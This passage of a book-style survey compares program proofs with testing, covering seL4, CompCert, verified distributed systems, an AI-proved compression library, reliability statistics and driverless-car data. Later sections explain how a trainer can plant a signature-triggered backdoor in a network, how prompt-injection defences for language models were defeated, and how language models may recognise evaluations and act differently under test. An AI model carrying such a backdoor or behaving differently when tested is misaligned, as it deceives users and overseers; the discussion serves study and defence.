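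With GCC at a moderate level of optimization, translation validation worked for every function in the original proof except those that deal directly with the hardware. At the next level, which the developers normally use, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. The timed system calls ran 15% to 38% slower at the moderate level. Translation validation removes the need to trust GCC, but it requires trusting the validation tool, the two solvers and the processor model.

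Code can match an insecure specification, so the group also proved that the seL4 specification enforces security. Under it, one program cannot change another's data without permission (integrity), learn its secrets (confidentiality) or cut off its resources (availability). The code refines the specification, so it enforces these properties too. Klein et al. estimate that proving them for the specification instead of directly for the code reduced the effort at least tenfold. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026.

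### The cost of proving seL4

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. About 9 of those 20 went into reusable tools and libraries, and the other 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The proof had 200,000 lines for about 8,500 lines of C, or more than 23 for each line of code. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a second kernel to take only 6 person-years. They also cited an industry rule of thumb that certifying software to a high security level costs $10,000 a line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million and give weaker assurance than a proof. Proof compares well on this basis only for software that would otherwise need such certification, and most software does not.

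Gernot Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, writes in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. One likely reason is that every operation must be proved to preserve every invariant. A system with twice as many operations tends to have about twice as many invariants, so there are about four times as many combinations to prove. If the specification of a ten-million-line system grew in proportion to its code, its proof would take about 15 million person-years by the same rule.

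If verification effort grows with the square of a specification's size n, splitting the specification into k equal modules reduces the effort from n² to n²/k. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the modules together would almost certainly need a longer specification than the whole. Splitting also doesn't work for a microkernel, whose functions depend too heavily on one another, but it may work better for the software that runs on top. Heiser's group is building an operating system, LionsOS, from components that mostly have fewer than 500 lines each. seL4 isolates these components so that each can be verified separately, and early trials suggest that automatic tools can do this.

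The seL4 figures are also relevant to the dispute between Maurer and De Millo and colleagues over whether a proof survives changes to the program. Each side was right about some changes. When the developers optimized code without changing what it did, repairing the proof took little work. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to verify. But adding interrupts and memory protection to an early version took 1.5 to 2 person-years of extra proof work. A new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel. Verifying it took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

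After each change, the developers run a program that rechecks every proof and identifies the parts that no longer work. Klein and colleagues also point out that verified code doesn't need fixes for implementation bugs, which are otherwise a frequent reason for changes.

### What the seL4 proofs leave out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the trusted computing base. The developers assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct and that the hardware behaves as their model predicts. They assume that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold fast copies of parts of memory. The proofs begin after the kernel has started, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. Some devices, such as network cards, can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so somebody must verify their drivers too. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing,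 so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

The proofs also apply only to a single processor core, although work on a multicore arrangement is under way. Other gaps are closing. In March 2026 Heiser expected the version of seL4 that limits each program's processor time to remain unverified until 2027, but Proofcraft finished verifying it for RISC-V, an open processor design, that June.

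Hardware does not always match the model. On one development board, Klein et al. often saw interrupts arrive that the kernel had switched off. According to the model this could not happen, so the code for handling such interrupts would never run and could seem safe to delete. The group answered that the model can include the faulty behaviour, and people can then prove that the kernel responds to it properly. But someone has to notice the fault first, as the group did by running the machine.

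Timing needed a separate analysis, which at first gave a worst case of about a second. That was far too slow for real-time use, so the developers redesigned parts of the kernel. Afterwards, the longest system call they could provoke took 81 microseconds, and the analysis gave a guaranteed upper bound of 436. The true worst case lies between these figures, because measurement can miss slower cases and the analysis is pessimistic wherever the processor's documentation is vague. Arm later stopped publishing the instruction timings that the analysis needs, so Heiser's group had to redo it for RISC-V.

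### seL4's record since 2009

The proof removed many bugs before anyone relied on the kernel. It uncovered 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or failures to update every part of the code, but many of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison puts testing at a disadvantage, because a few student projects are not a serious test campaign. A later proof of a fast route for passing messages also uncovered a few defects in rare cases. Fixing them meant adding checks, which raised the time for a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, though further work reduced it to 227.

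According to the seL4 maintainers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code through testing or use since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the parts that rest on assumptions about hardware or compilers. Unverified configurations, which add features such as multicore support, had more serious defects. For example, the seL4 (2025) release notes describe a bug in x86 virtual machine support that could crash the whole system and was present in every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0.

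The record comes from the kernel's maintainers and depends on what they count as verified code. The strongest evidence against it is in their own release notes. seL4 (2024) describes a fault on some Arm processors, present since version 4.0.0, in how the kernel cleared memory. The kernel wrote zeros over the old contents but did not push the zeros all the way from the cache to main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The maintainers write that this "breaks functional correctness" in one sense, though they consider it unlikely that anybody could exploit it. The proof was still valid, but it could not have caught the fault because its model has no caches, and in the model memory is clear as soon as the kernel writes the zeros.

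Another fault may have been in the specification. On 64-bit Arm processors, the kernel could sometimes undo a program's change to a virtual machine's timer. Two people found this independently, one while working on the integrity proof. The functional correctness proof for these processors was already complete in 2024, so if it covered this code, the specification must have contained the same mistake.

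Another cache problem appeared in July 2026. The seL4 (2026) notes for version 16 describe a possible crash on 32-bit Arm processors when a program asked for cache maintenance on memory no longer in use. For version 17, the seL4 developers audited the parts of the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover, and they thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues they fixed.

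It is harder to say how many bugs seL4 would have had without the proof. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, which would mean 10 to 30 in a kernel of this size. Comparisons with Linux are of limited use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an AI system had found 948 flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user take control of the machine. Linux has tens of millions of lines, so this is less than one such flaw per 10,000 lines, and a kernel as small as seL4 might have had none by luck.

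The best comparison is between the verified and unverified parts of seL4, because the same developers wrote both to similar standards. The comparison is imperfect, since the unverified parts include some of the most difficult code, such as multicore support. But the 10,000 verified lines have had no defects in 15 years, while defects have recurred in the code just outside the proof, and this is strong evidence that the proof made a difference.

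### CompCert and Csmith

The main theorem about CompCert is semantic preservation. Monniaux and Boulmé state it in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), a survey of what could still go wrong, and take the details from the compiler's source code. By their account, the theorem applies if CompCert succeeds in compiling the C program and the program runs without undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array. The assembly code then has the same observable behaviour as the C program, meaning the same sequence of interactions with the outside world. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this theorem, so users also need to know that CompCert accepts the programs they write.

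Some parts of CompCert don't need their own proof. For example, an unproved program decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers, and CompCert then checks the result, much as translation validation checks the output of GCC.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), from the University of Utah, reports the best-known test of CompCert. The group used Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output, a single number summarizing the program's variables at the end. They didn't need to know the right answer in advance, because a compiler whose number differed from the majority's probably had a bug.

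The same C program can behave differently when compiled by two correct compilers. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several results. To avoid these behaviours, Csmith analyses each program as it generates it, discards unsafe fragments and adds checks that run with the program.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler crashed on at least one valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

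CompCert also had bugs. It compiled one comparison of −1 with a logical expression incorrectly, giving 0 instead of 1. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that reads the C program, which had not been proved correct at the time. Another problem was in the specification of the PowerPC processor, which left out the 16-bit limit on numbers in some instructions. CompCert could therefore produce instructions with numbers that were too large. The assembler, the program that turns the instructions into binary, rejected them.

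Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which rearranges programs to make them faster, but they found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. They used about six years of processor time testing the development version of CompCert with Csmith, and by early 2011 it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find any wrong-code errors this way.

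This is better evidence than seL4's record, because outsiders collected it and ran the same kind of test on verified and unverified compilers. But Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory, so the six years of testing do not show how well CompCert handles these. Testing also greatly improved the other compilers. The rate at which GCC and LLVM crashed fell at least a thousandfold over the versions that Yang and colleagues compared. And testing found CompCert's front-end bugs, which led its main developer to extend the proof to more of the front end.

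### Bugs at the edge of CompCert's proof

The first version of the theorem covered only programs that CompCert compiled as a single unit. Most large programs consist of many files, which people compile separately and then link. Researchers extending the proof to this case found that version 2.4 could compile such programs incorrectly. In their example, one file sets a variable x to 1 and then writes 0 to it through a pointer that another file defines. The program should have printed x + x as 0, but it printed 2 because CompCert wrongly treated x as still being 1. The original theorem was still true, but it did not apply to the way most people use a compiler. Version 2.7 extended the proof to separate compilation.

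The same researchers found a bug that needed no linking. CompCert relied on helper functions with particular names for some arithmetic, and an axiom in the proof stated that these names always referred to the right functions. The proof's reasoning was valid, but a program could make the axiom false by defining its own function with one of those names. In the researchers' example, converting 5.0 to an integer then gave 3.

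Monniaux and Boulmé examined the rest of the trusted base and concluded that none of the problems found in CompCert were in its verified parts. That is true only if a false axiom doesn't count as part of the verified code. Most bugs were in the final stage of compilation, where unproved code expands the last few instructions and prints them as text for the assembler. For some rarely used instructions, CompCert printed the arguments in the wrong order. A research version printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result, and randomly generated programs exposed the mistake. A built-in routine for copying memory could produce wrong code on four kinds of processor.

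Other mistakes were in the specifications of instructions, which have to list every register that an instruction may overwrite by using it for temporary storage. Several lists were incomplete. No release seems to have produced wrong code as a result, because CompCert did not keep anything important in those registers. But somebody could have added an optimization that kept important values there, proved it correct and obtained a compiler that produced wrong code.

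Monniaux and Boulmé blame many of these bugs on tedious code and a lack of systematic testing, and recommend ordinary remedies such as testing every case. They also think academics worry too much about Coq (now Rocq), the proof assistant behind CompCert, and about the tool that turns its definitions into a running program. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but they know of none that made CompCert produce wrong code. They think it very unlikely that such a bug would lead someone to prove something false by accident without noticing.

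### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a set of computers that cooperate over a network, for example to keep copies of the same data. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

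Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the protocols by which the computers coordinate, which are hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs. They then built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the bugs automatically.

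These were research prototypes, and their connecting code had been used much less than seL4's or CompCert's. A proof that leaves out the network and the disk also misses more of the possible failures in a distributed system than in a compiler, which only has to turn one file into another.

### A compression library that AI agents proved

Few projects could spare the 11 person-years that seL4 took, but AI is now reducing the work required. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, the verified version of zlib, and proved it correct on their own. The blog's writer then removed all the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up too early, and asked another AI agent, Claude, to find bugs in it.

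Claude ran 16 fuzzing programs in parallel for about 19 hours, along with other tools for detecting memory errors, and wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib. It did not know about the proofs, and described the code as one of the most memory-safe it had analysed.

The overflow in the Lean runtime closely resembles the old bug in binary search. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them than they can hold. A 156-byte file can trigger this by falsely stating the size of its contents.

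The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. It used the size stated in the archive without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program request more memory than the machine had and crash. The standard unzip program checks the stated size against the size of the file. No theorems had been proved about the archive reader, although the blog's writer had set up the experiment believing that only verified code remained. If somebody testing a verified library can misjudge which parts have proofs, its users probably will too.

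lean-zip shows that people no longer have to write every proof themselves. It does not show that a proof like seL4's has become cheap. Compression turns one sequence of bytes into another, and its main theorem takes only a few lines to state, whereas the seL4 proof had to maintain more than 150 invariants across every operation. Agents also do not remove the need to decide what to prove. Nobody had specified what the archive reader should do with a dishonest file, and faster proving would not have helped with that.

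AI has also made finding bugs cheaper, which changes the value of a proof. OpenAI spent $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw, to find 948 flaws in Linux and generate patches for them. When a search took months of an expert's time, a rare bug in an obscure part of a program might stay hidden for years. Owners of unverified software can no longer count on this, and neither can developers of verified software, because its unproved parts are also easier to search.

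### The critics' predictions

De Millo and colleagues were wrong that nobody would ever verify a real program. Richard Hill was also too optimistic about testing in his 1979 letter. GCC and LLVM had large test suites and many users, yet Csmith still found hundreds of bugs in them. Csmith also provided some of the objective evidence for verification that De Millo and colleagues had found missing, at least for the middle of a compiler.

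When both are written in the same notation, seL4's abstract specification is a third as long as its C code. It also uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to check. Joshua Turner's objection that a specification is as long and error-prone as the program therefore does not fit seL4. The objection applies better to CompCert, whose specification has to describe the C language and several processors in detail, and these descriptions did contain mistakes.

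The evidence on the Titanic effect is mixed. The seL4 developers kept testing after they had a proof, and they run hundreds of tests for every change to the code, partly to check the proof's assumptions and partly to confirm that the specification describes what they intended. CompCert's developers had not systematically tested the unproved code that prints instructions, which contained most of its bugs. Nobody has shown that confidence in the proof was why they hadn't tested it.

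Fetzer and Barwise were right that the gap between a model and a machine matters in practice. The cache faults in seL4 arose in that gap, as did many of the bugs in CompCert and the distributed systems. The proofs were still useful, contrary to what some readers of Fetzer concluded. Because people knew about the gap, they knew where to look for bugs, and Fonseca and colleagues built a successful testing tool that searched there.

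The critics' doubts about specifications have held up best. A kernel, a compiler and a compression library are unusually easy to specify. The C standard already described what a compiler should do, however imperfectly, and it is easy to state that decompressing a file should give back the original. Many systems can also reuse a kernel or a compiler, so the work of proving it correct benefits all of them. None of these successes resembled the French railway payroll, which had only one customer.

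## How much reliability can testing demonstrate, in ordinary software and in learned systems?

Most software has not been proved correct, so people decide whether to rely on it by running it and seeing how often it fails. A short calculation gives the lowest failure rate that a given amount of testing can support. Testing can easily support a claim of one failure in a thousand uses, but it cannot support the very low failure rates required for aircraft.

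### Failure-free testing

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its inputs. The probability that it handles n randomly chosen inputs correctly is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which is about 5% when n is 3/p. So a program with a failure rate of p or higher would pass all 3/p tests at most 5% of the time. A tester who sees no failures in 3/p tests therefore has 95% statistical confidence that the failure rate is below p.

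An engineer can support the claim that a network mislabels fewer than one in a thousand photographs from a certain camera by testing it on 3,000 photographs from that camera, provided it labels them all correctly. If it mislabels one, the engineer needs about 4,700 photographs in total, which are not difficult to collect.

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By this calculation, demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still take 342 years. The requirement is not excessive, because a system that only just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability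 for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to calculate how likely a program is to get through its next thousand hours, which an engineer can't learn from a confidence level. They assumed that failures occur at random, at a constant but unknown rate. In the Bayesian approach, an observer starts with a belief about that rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no idea of the rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and only a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. A 50% chance of surviving another billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of observation first.

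An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a stronger belief. In the simplest version of this model, the observer credits the program with b hours of failure-free running before the test begins. The probability that it runs another t hours without failure, after passing a test of t₀ hours, is then (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). If b is a million hours, then before any testing the observer gives the program an even chance of lasting another million hours. After a perfect 1,000-hour test, the observer gives it an even chance of lasting another 1,001,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence comes from the initial belief, so that belief needs a justification other than the test.

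Even if a developer's method has produced good enough software ten times out of ten, that record is not enough evidence for an aircraft. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time, and a 1 in 12 chance of failure is far too high. They thought that proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote that "the set of these problems is now empty". The best candidates to have joined that set since are the seL4 kernel and the middle of the CompCert compiler.

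### Repairs and backup versions

Developers repair the faults that testing reveals, so a program should become more reliable as testing goes on. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and repairs, and testing to that point had taken 22 times as long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but the total testing time was 70 times that figure. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs take longer to reach and improve the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

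In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment with six programs to estimate how far repairs could improve reliability. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. On average, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs before its chance of failing in a ten-hour flight fell below one in a billion. The last of those 23 bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear, and the last bug in each of the other programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

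They found one exception, a system that receives only one input a day. If a tester can run and check each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing is enough to reach the same level. But a flight-control computer typically handles ten or more inputs a second, so a tester cannot run through its working life much faster than real time.

Engineers get very reliable hardware from unreliable parts by using several copies, and some hoped the same approach would work for software. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority result. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, each program would fail about every 12 days, but the system would fail about once in 93 million hours.

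Separately written programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Similarly, adversarial examples designed to fool one neural network often fool others trained separately.

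Testing cannot establish whether different versions of a very reliable program fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then about a thousand times as frequent as independence would predict, yet a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none.

### Hoare's question

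By the 1990s, millions of people relied on software that nobody had proved correct or tested for close to 342,000 years. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, asked why it worked so well. His 1969 paper had helped start the study of program proofs, and he now accepted that the danger had been "far less serious than predicted". Donald MacKenzie had found several thousand deaths reliably attributable to dependence on computers, but only about ten resulted from software errors, mostly miscalculated radiation doses for cancer patients. Telephone networks ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, even though developers changed the code thousands of times a year.

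Part of Hoare's answer was good management: experienced engineers reviewed each stage of a project, and designers had to convince their colleagues before starting the next. He also thought that people misunderstood what tests were for. In a well-run factory, staff inspect the whole production line after a failed test, because the same process will keep making faulty products. Software tests can likewise expose weak methods and careless programmers. Passing a severe set of tests at the first attempt is good evidence about how a program's developers work, and so about the parts of the program that the tests missed.

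Most developers, however, fixed the bug and carried on, and this worked too. Hoare compared it to swatting the mosquitoes that bite you instead of draining the swamp. Swatting works if a few mosquitoes bite at once and the great majority hardly ever bite. People use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so developers soon find the bugs that affect ordinary use. The bugs that remain might each cause trouble once in 5,000 years. If users still report a hundred of these a year, the system must contain about half a million. Even if developers fixed every reported bug, they would need a thousand years to remove a fifth of the total, and Hoare thought it better to leave them alone.

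Programmers also wrote many checks for conditions that should never arise, and made their programs ignore messages that looked implausible. Telephone exchanges ran programs that searched for suspicious records and reset them to safe values, which increased the time between crashes from hours to months. Losing an occasional call is acceptable in a telephone exchange, but Hoare would not have recommended this method for air traffic control.

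In his last explanation, he gave some credit to research on proofs. Theorists studying what makes programs easier to reason about had helped to establish two practices. Programmers had largely stopped using instructions that jump to arbitrary places in a program, and compilers had begun to check that each variable held the right type of data.

This is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini, who agreed that some complex software was extremely reliable. They mentioned American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but argued that nobody could have known this before the switches had been in service for a long time. Even then the record was an imperfect guide, because the network had a major outage in January 1990.

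Hoare's comparison of bugs to gentle mosquitoes also holds only for ordinary users. An attacker who knows about a bug can trigger it on the first attempt, even if normal use would trigger it only once in 5,000 years, and AI has made such bugs much easier to find.

Some of his explanations carry over to neural networks better than others. An engineer can surround a network with checks that reject implausible outputs and rerun every old test after each change. But reviews and debugging work less well, because nobody chose the weights and correcting one mistake can cause others.

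### Four assumptions behind the statistics

The 3/p calculation depends on four assumptions. The trials must be independent and must come from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions the system meets in actual use. The system must stay the same, and the tester must recognise a failure when it happens. These assumptions often fail for ordinary software, and all four are harder to satisfy for learned systems.

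Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. For a neural network, even small differences between environments may matter. An engineer who has tested a network on 3,000 summer photographs has no direct evidence of how it performs on winter ones, and has to test it on those too to find out whether the season matters.

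Large collections of test data can contain much less evidence than their size suggests. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in two minutes. If the network recognises a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably recognise the same pedestrian in the next, so these frames amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Failures in use can also happen together. If every car in a fleet runs the same network, an unusual kind of roadworks can cause errors in all of them on the same day.

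Developers also update learned systems often, and strictly speaking, each retraining resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. Strigini (2025), in the mailing list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that the assumption of an unchanged system is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under ideal conditions certainly fails under real ones.

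A crash is easy to recognise as a failure, but a plausible wrong answer is harder to detect, and Csmith needed to compare the outputs of several compilers to do so. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier article in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt then concerns the test equipment and the oracle (whatever decides whether each result is right) rather than the number of trials. For a neural network, the oracle is often a person who labels pictures, or another network. If one label in a hundred is wrong, the test cannot by itself confirm an error rate of one in a thousand.

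### Driverless cars

Road traffic is a good test of these ideas because the roads provide the operational profile and a serious crash is hard to overlook. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by this rate) without killing anybody. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

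Cars that never killed anyone would need the fewest test miles to demonstrate a low death rate. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Showing that the cars were safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles if their true death rate was 20% lower, and 215 billion if it was 5% lower. Less serious events are much easier to study because they happen more often. If its cars drove 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone, a company could show that they injured people no more often than human drivers do.

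Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years "just silly", because it assumes only 100 cars. He is right that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify putting large numbers of cars on the road in the first place. Most types of airliner have turned out to be safe, but a regulator has to judge a new type's safety before it has carried any passengers.

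Large-scale use adds further evidence. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel, according to figures the company published and summarised in a post that September. The cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. These percentages imply about 3 serious crashes instead of about 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of about 1,024.

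Chance cannot explain differences this large. With 3 serious crashes observed, we can be 95% confident that the underlying average for this distance is below 8, still far less than 58. Kalra and Paddock's largest mileages were those needed to show small reductions in deaths, which are very rare. Waymo's improvement is large, and serious injuries are more common than deaths.

The figures come from Waymo, but they rest on crash reports that it has to file with the federal road safety regulator, and anybody can download the data. The comparison involves some judgement, such as Waymo's decision to raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the results do not show that Waymo's cars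 are safer than a sober, attentive person.

Waymo's data also show how the four assumptions work in practice. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow, so it provides little evidence about driving on motorways or in snow. It combines all versions of Waymo's software, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for firm conclusions. If a new version were worse than the average of the old ones, these figures would take a long time to show it. Waymo therefore relies on a separate safety review before it releases each version.

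The company says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates, and it does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. It has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation is a sensible way to study rare events, but the results depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the cars and the people in them.

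Waymo's record is probably the best statistical evidence of reliability for any learned system that can kill people. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one every 3.6 million hours, at an average of 25 miles an hour. The aircraft requirement is nearly 300 times stricter. Waymo also needed years of public use to gather this evidence, as Littlewood and Strigini would have expected.

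### Defences that passed their designers' tests

The operational profile is a poor guide to reliability when somebody wants a system to fail, because that person will look for inputs that ordinary use almost never produces. This is less of a problem for a Waymo, since other drivers seldom try to make it crash.

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, has a long record of defences that passed their designers' tests and later failed against new attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The designers had tested each defence against known attacks, but Athalye and colleagues defeated six completely and one partly.

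All seven had the same weakness. An attacker usually finds an adversarial example by calculating the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel affects the network's output, and then changing the pixels in the most damaging direction. Some defences rounded the brightness of each pixel to one of a few levels. A slight change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixels. The adversarial examples still exist, but this method no longer finds them. Athalye and colleagues treated the rounding as a smooth function when calculating the gradient, then tried the resulting images on the real network. For defences that relied on random changes to the image, they averaged the gradient over many random choices.

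Researchers learned from this and began to test their own defences with attacks designed to break them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past 13 more defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated 12 defences meant to protect language models from malicious prompts, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

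The designers' results were accurate for the attacks they tested. If 10,000 images produced by one attack fail to fool a network, that is good evidence that the next image from the same attack will fail too, but it is very little evidence about how the network will handle an attack invented later. A designer also has less reason than a rival to keep looking for a better attack.

But testing exposed all these weaknesses, and some defences survived it. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the results for adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. The many failures encouraged other researchers to look for defences that come with a proof, such as randomised smoothing.

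### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even a skilled and patient tester can fail to ever find a weakness in a network. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The trainer wants to be able to change the network's decision on any input by altering the input slightly, without the customer finding out.

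Their construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update came from its maker. The maker produces signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with a matching public key. The dishonest trainer adds a component to the network that reads certain small details of the input as a message and a signature, and changes the network's answer only if the signature is valid. If the network decides on loans, for example, the trainer could get a rejected application approved by adjusting a few insignificant digits so that they form a valid signature.

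Suppose the customer can only submit inputs and look at the answers, which is called black-box testing. To find an input on which the altered network differs from an honest one, the customer would have to produce a valid signature without the secret key. Cryptographers believe that no practical amount of computing can do this, and much of the internet's security depends on their being right. So if the signatures are secure, no feasible black-box test can find even one such input. Seeing some of the trainer's altered applications would not help the customer make new ones.

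This is consistent with the 3/p calculation. The customer's tests would correctly show that backdoor failures are extremely rare on ordinary loan applications, but somebody who has the key can still trigger them deliberately.

A dishonest programmer could hide the same check in an ordinary program, but a reviewer who read the code might notice it. A customer who can inspect the network might also find this backdoor, because the network has to contain the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor, for some simple kinds of network, that stays hidden even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. It requires stronger assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. Nobody has proved a similar result for every kind of network, so inspection may still find backdoors that black-box testing cannot.

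### Tests that the system recognises

A test is poor evidence about ordinary use if the system can tell when it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software deliberately written to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. The cars emitted far more on the road.

Language models can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether conversations came from a test or real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Developers reported further signs of this in models they released in 2026.

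A model that detects a test may behave differently in it than in actual use. If it does, the trials no longer come from the operational profile, and passing more of the same tests would show only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Testers can make their tests more realistic or study records of actual use, although a failure in actual use may already have hurt someone.

### Faults that nobody thought to specify

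Despite these limits, testing provides evidence that a proof does not, because it runs the system people will use. Hoare noted that only testing can check that the program on a customer's machine is the one the customer ordered. This also matters for neural networks because developers often round a network's weights to save memory before release, and a proof about the original weights may not apply to the rounded ones.

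Testing can also check proofs. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that although the tools for formal verification had improved, nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such a record, it is hard to quantify how much confidence a proof deserves. The bugs found by Csmith in CompCert and by fuzzing around lean-zip are the kind of evidence they wanted.

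Finally, testers do not need a formal specification, so they can find faults that nobody had thought to rule out. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, discovered adversarial examples in 2013 by searching for small alterations to images that would change a trained classifier's output. Until then, hardly anyone working on these networks had thought to require local robustness, the property that researchers have since tried hardest to prove.

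## How is a property of a neural network proved, and how far do the methods reach?

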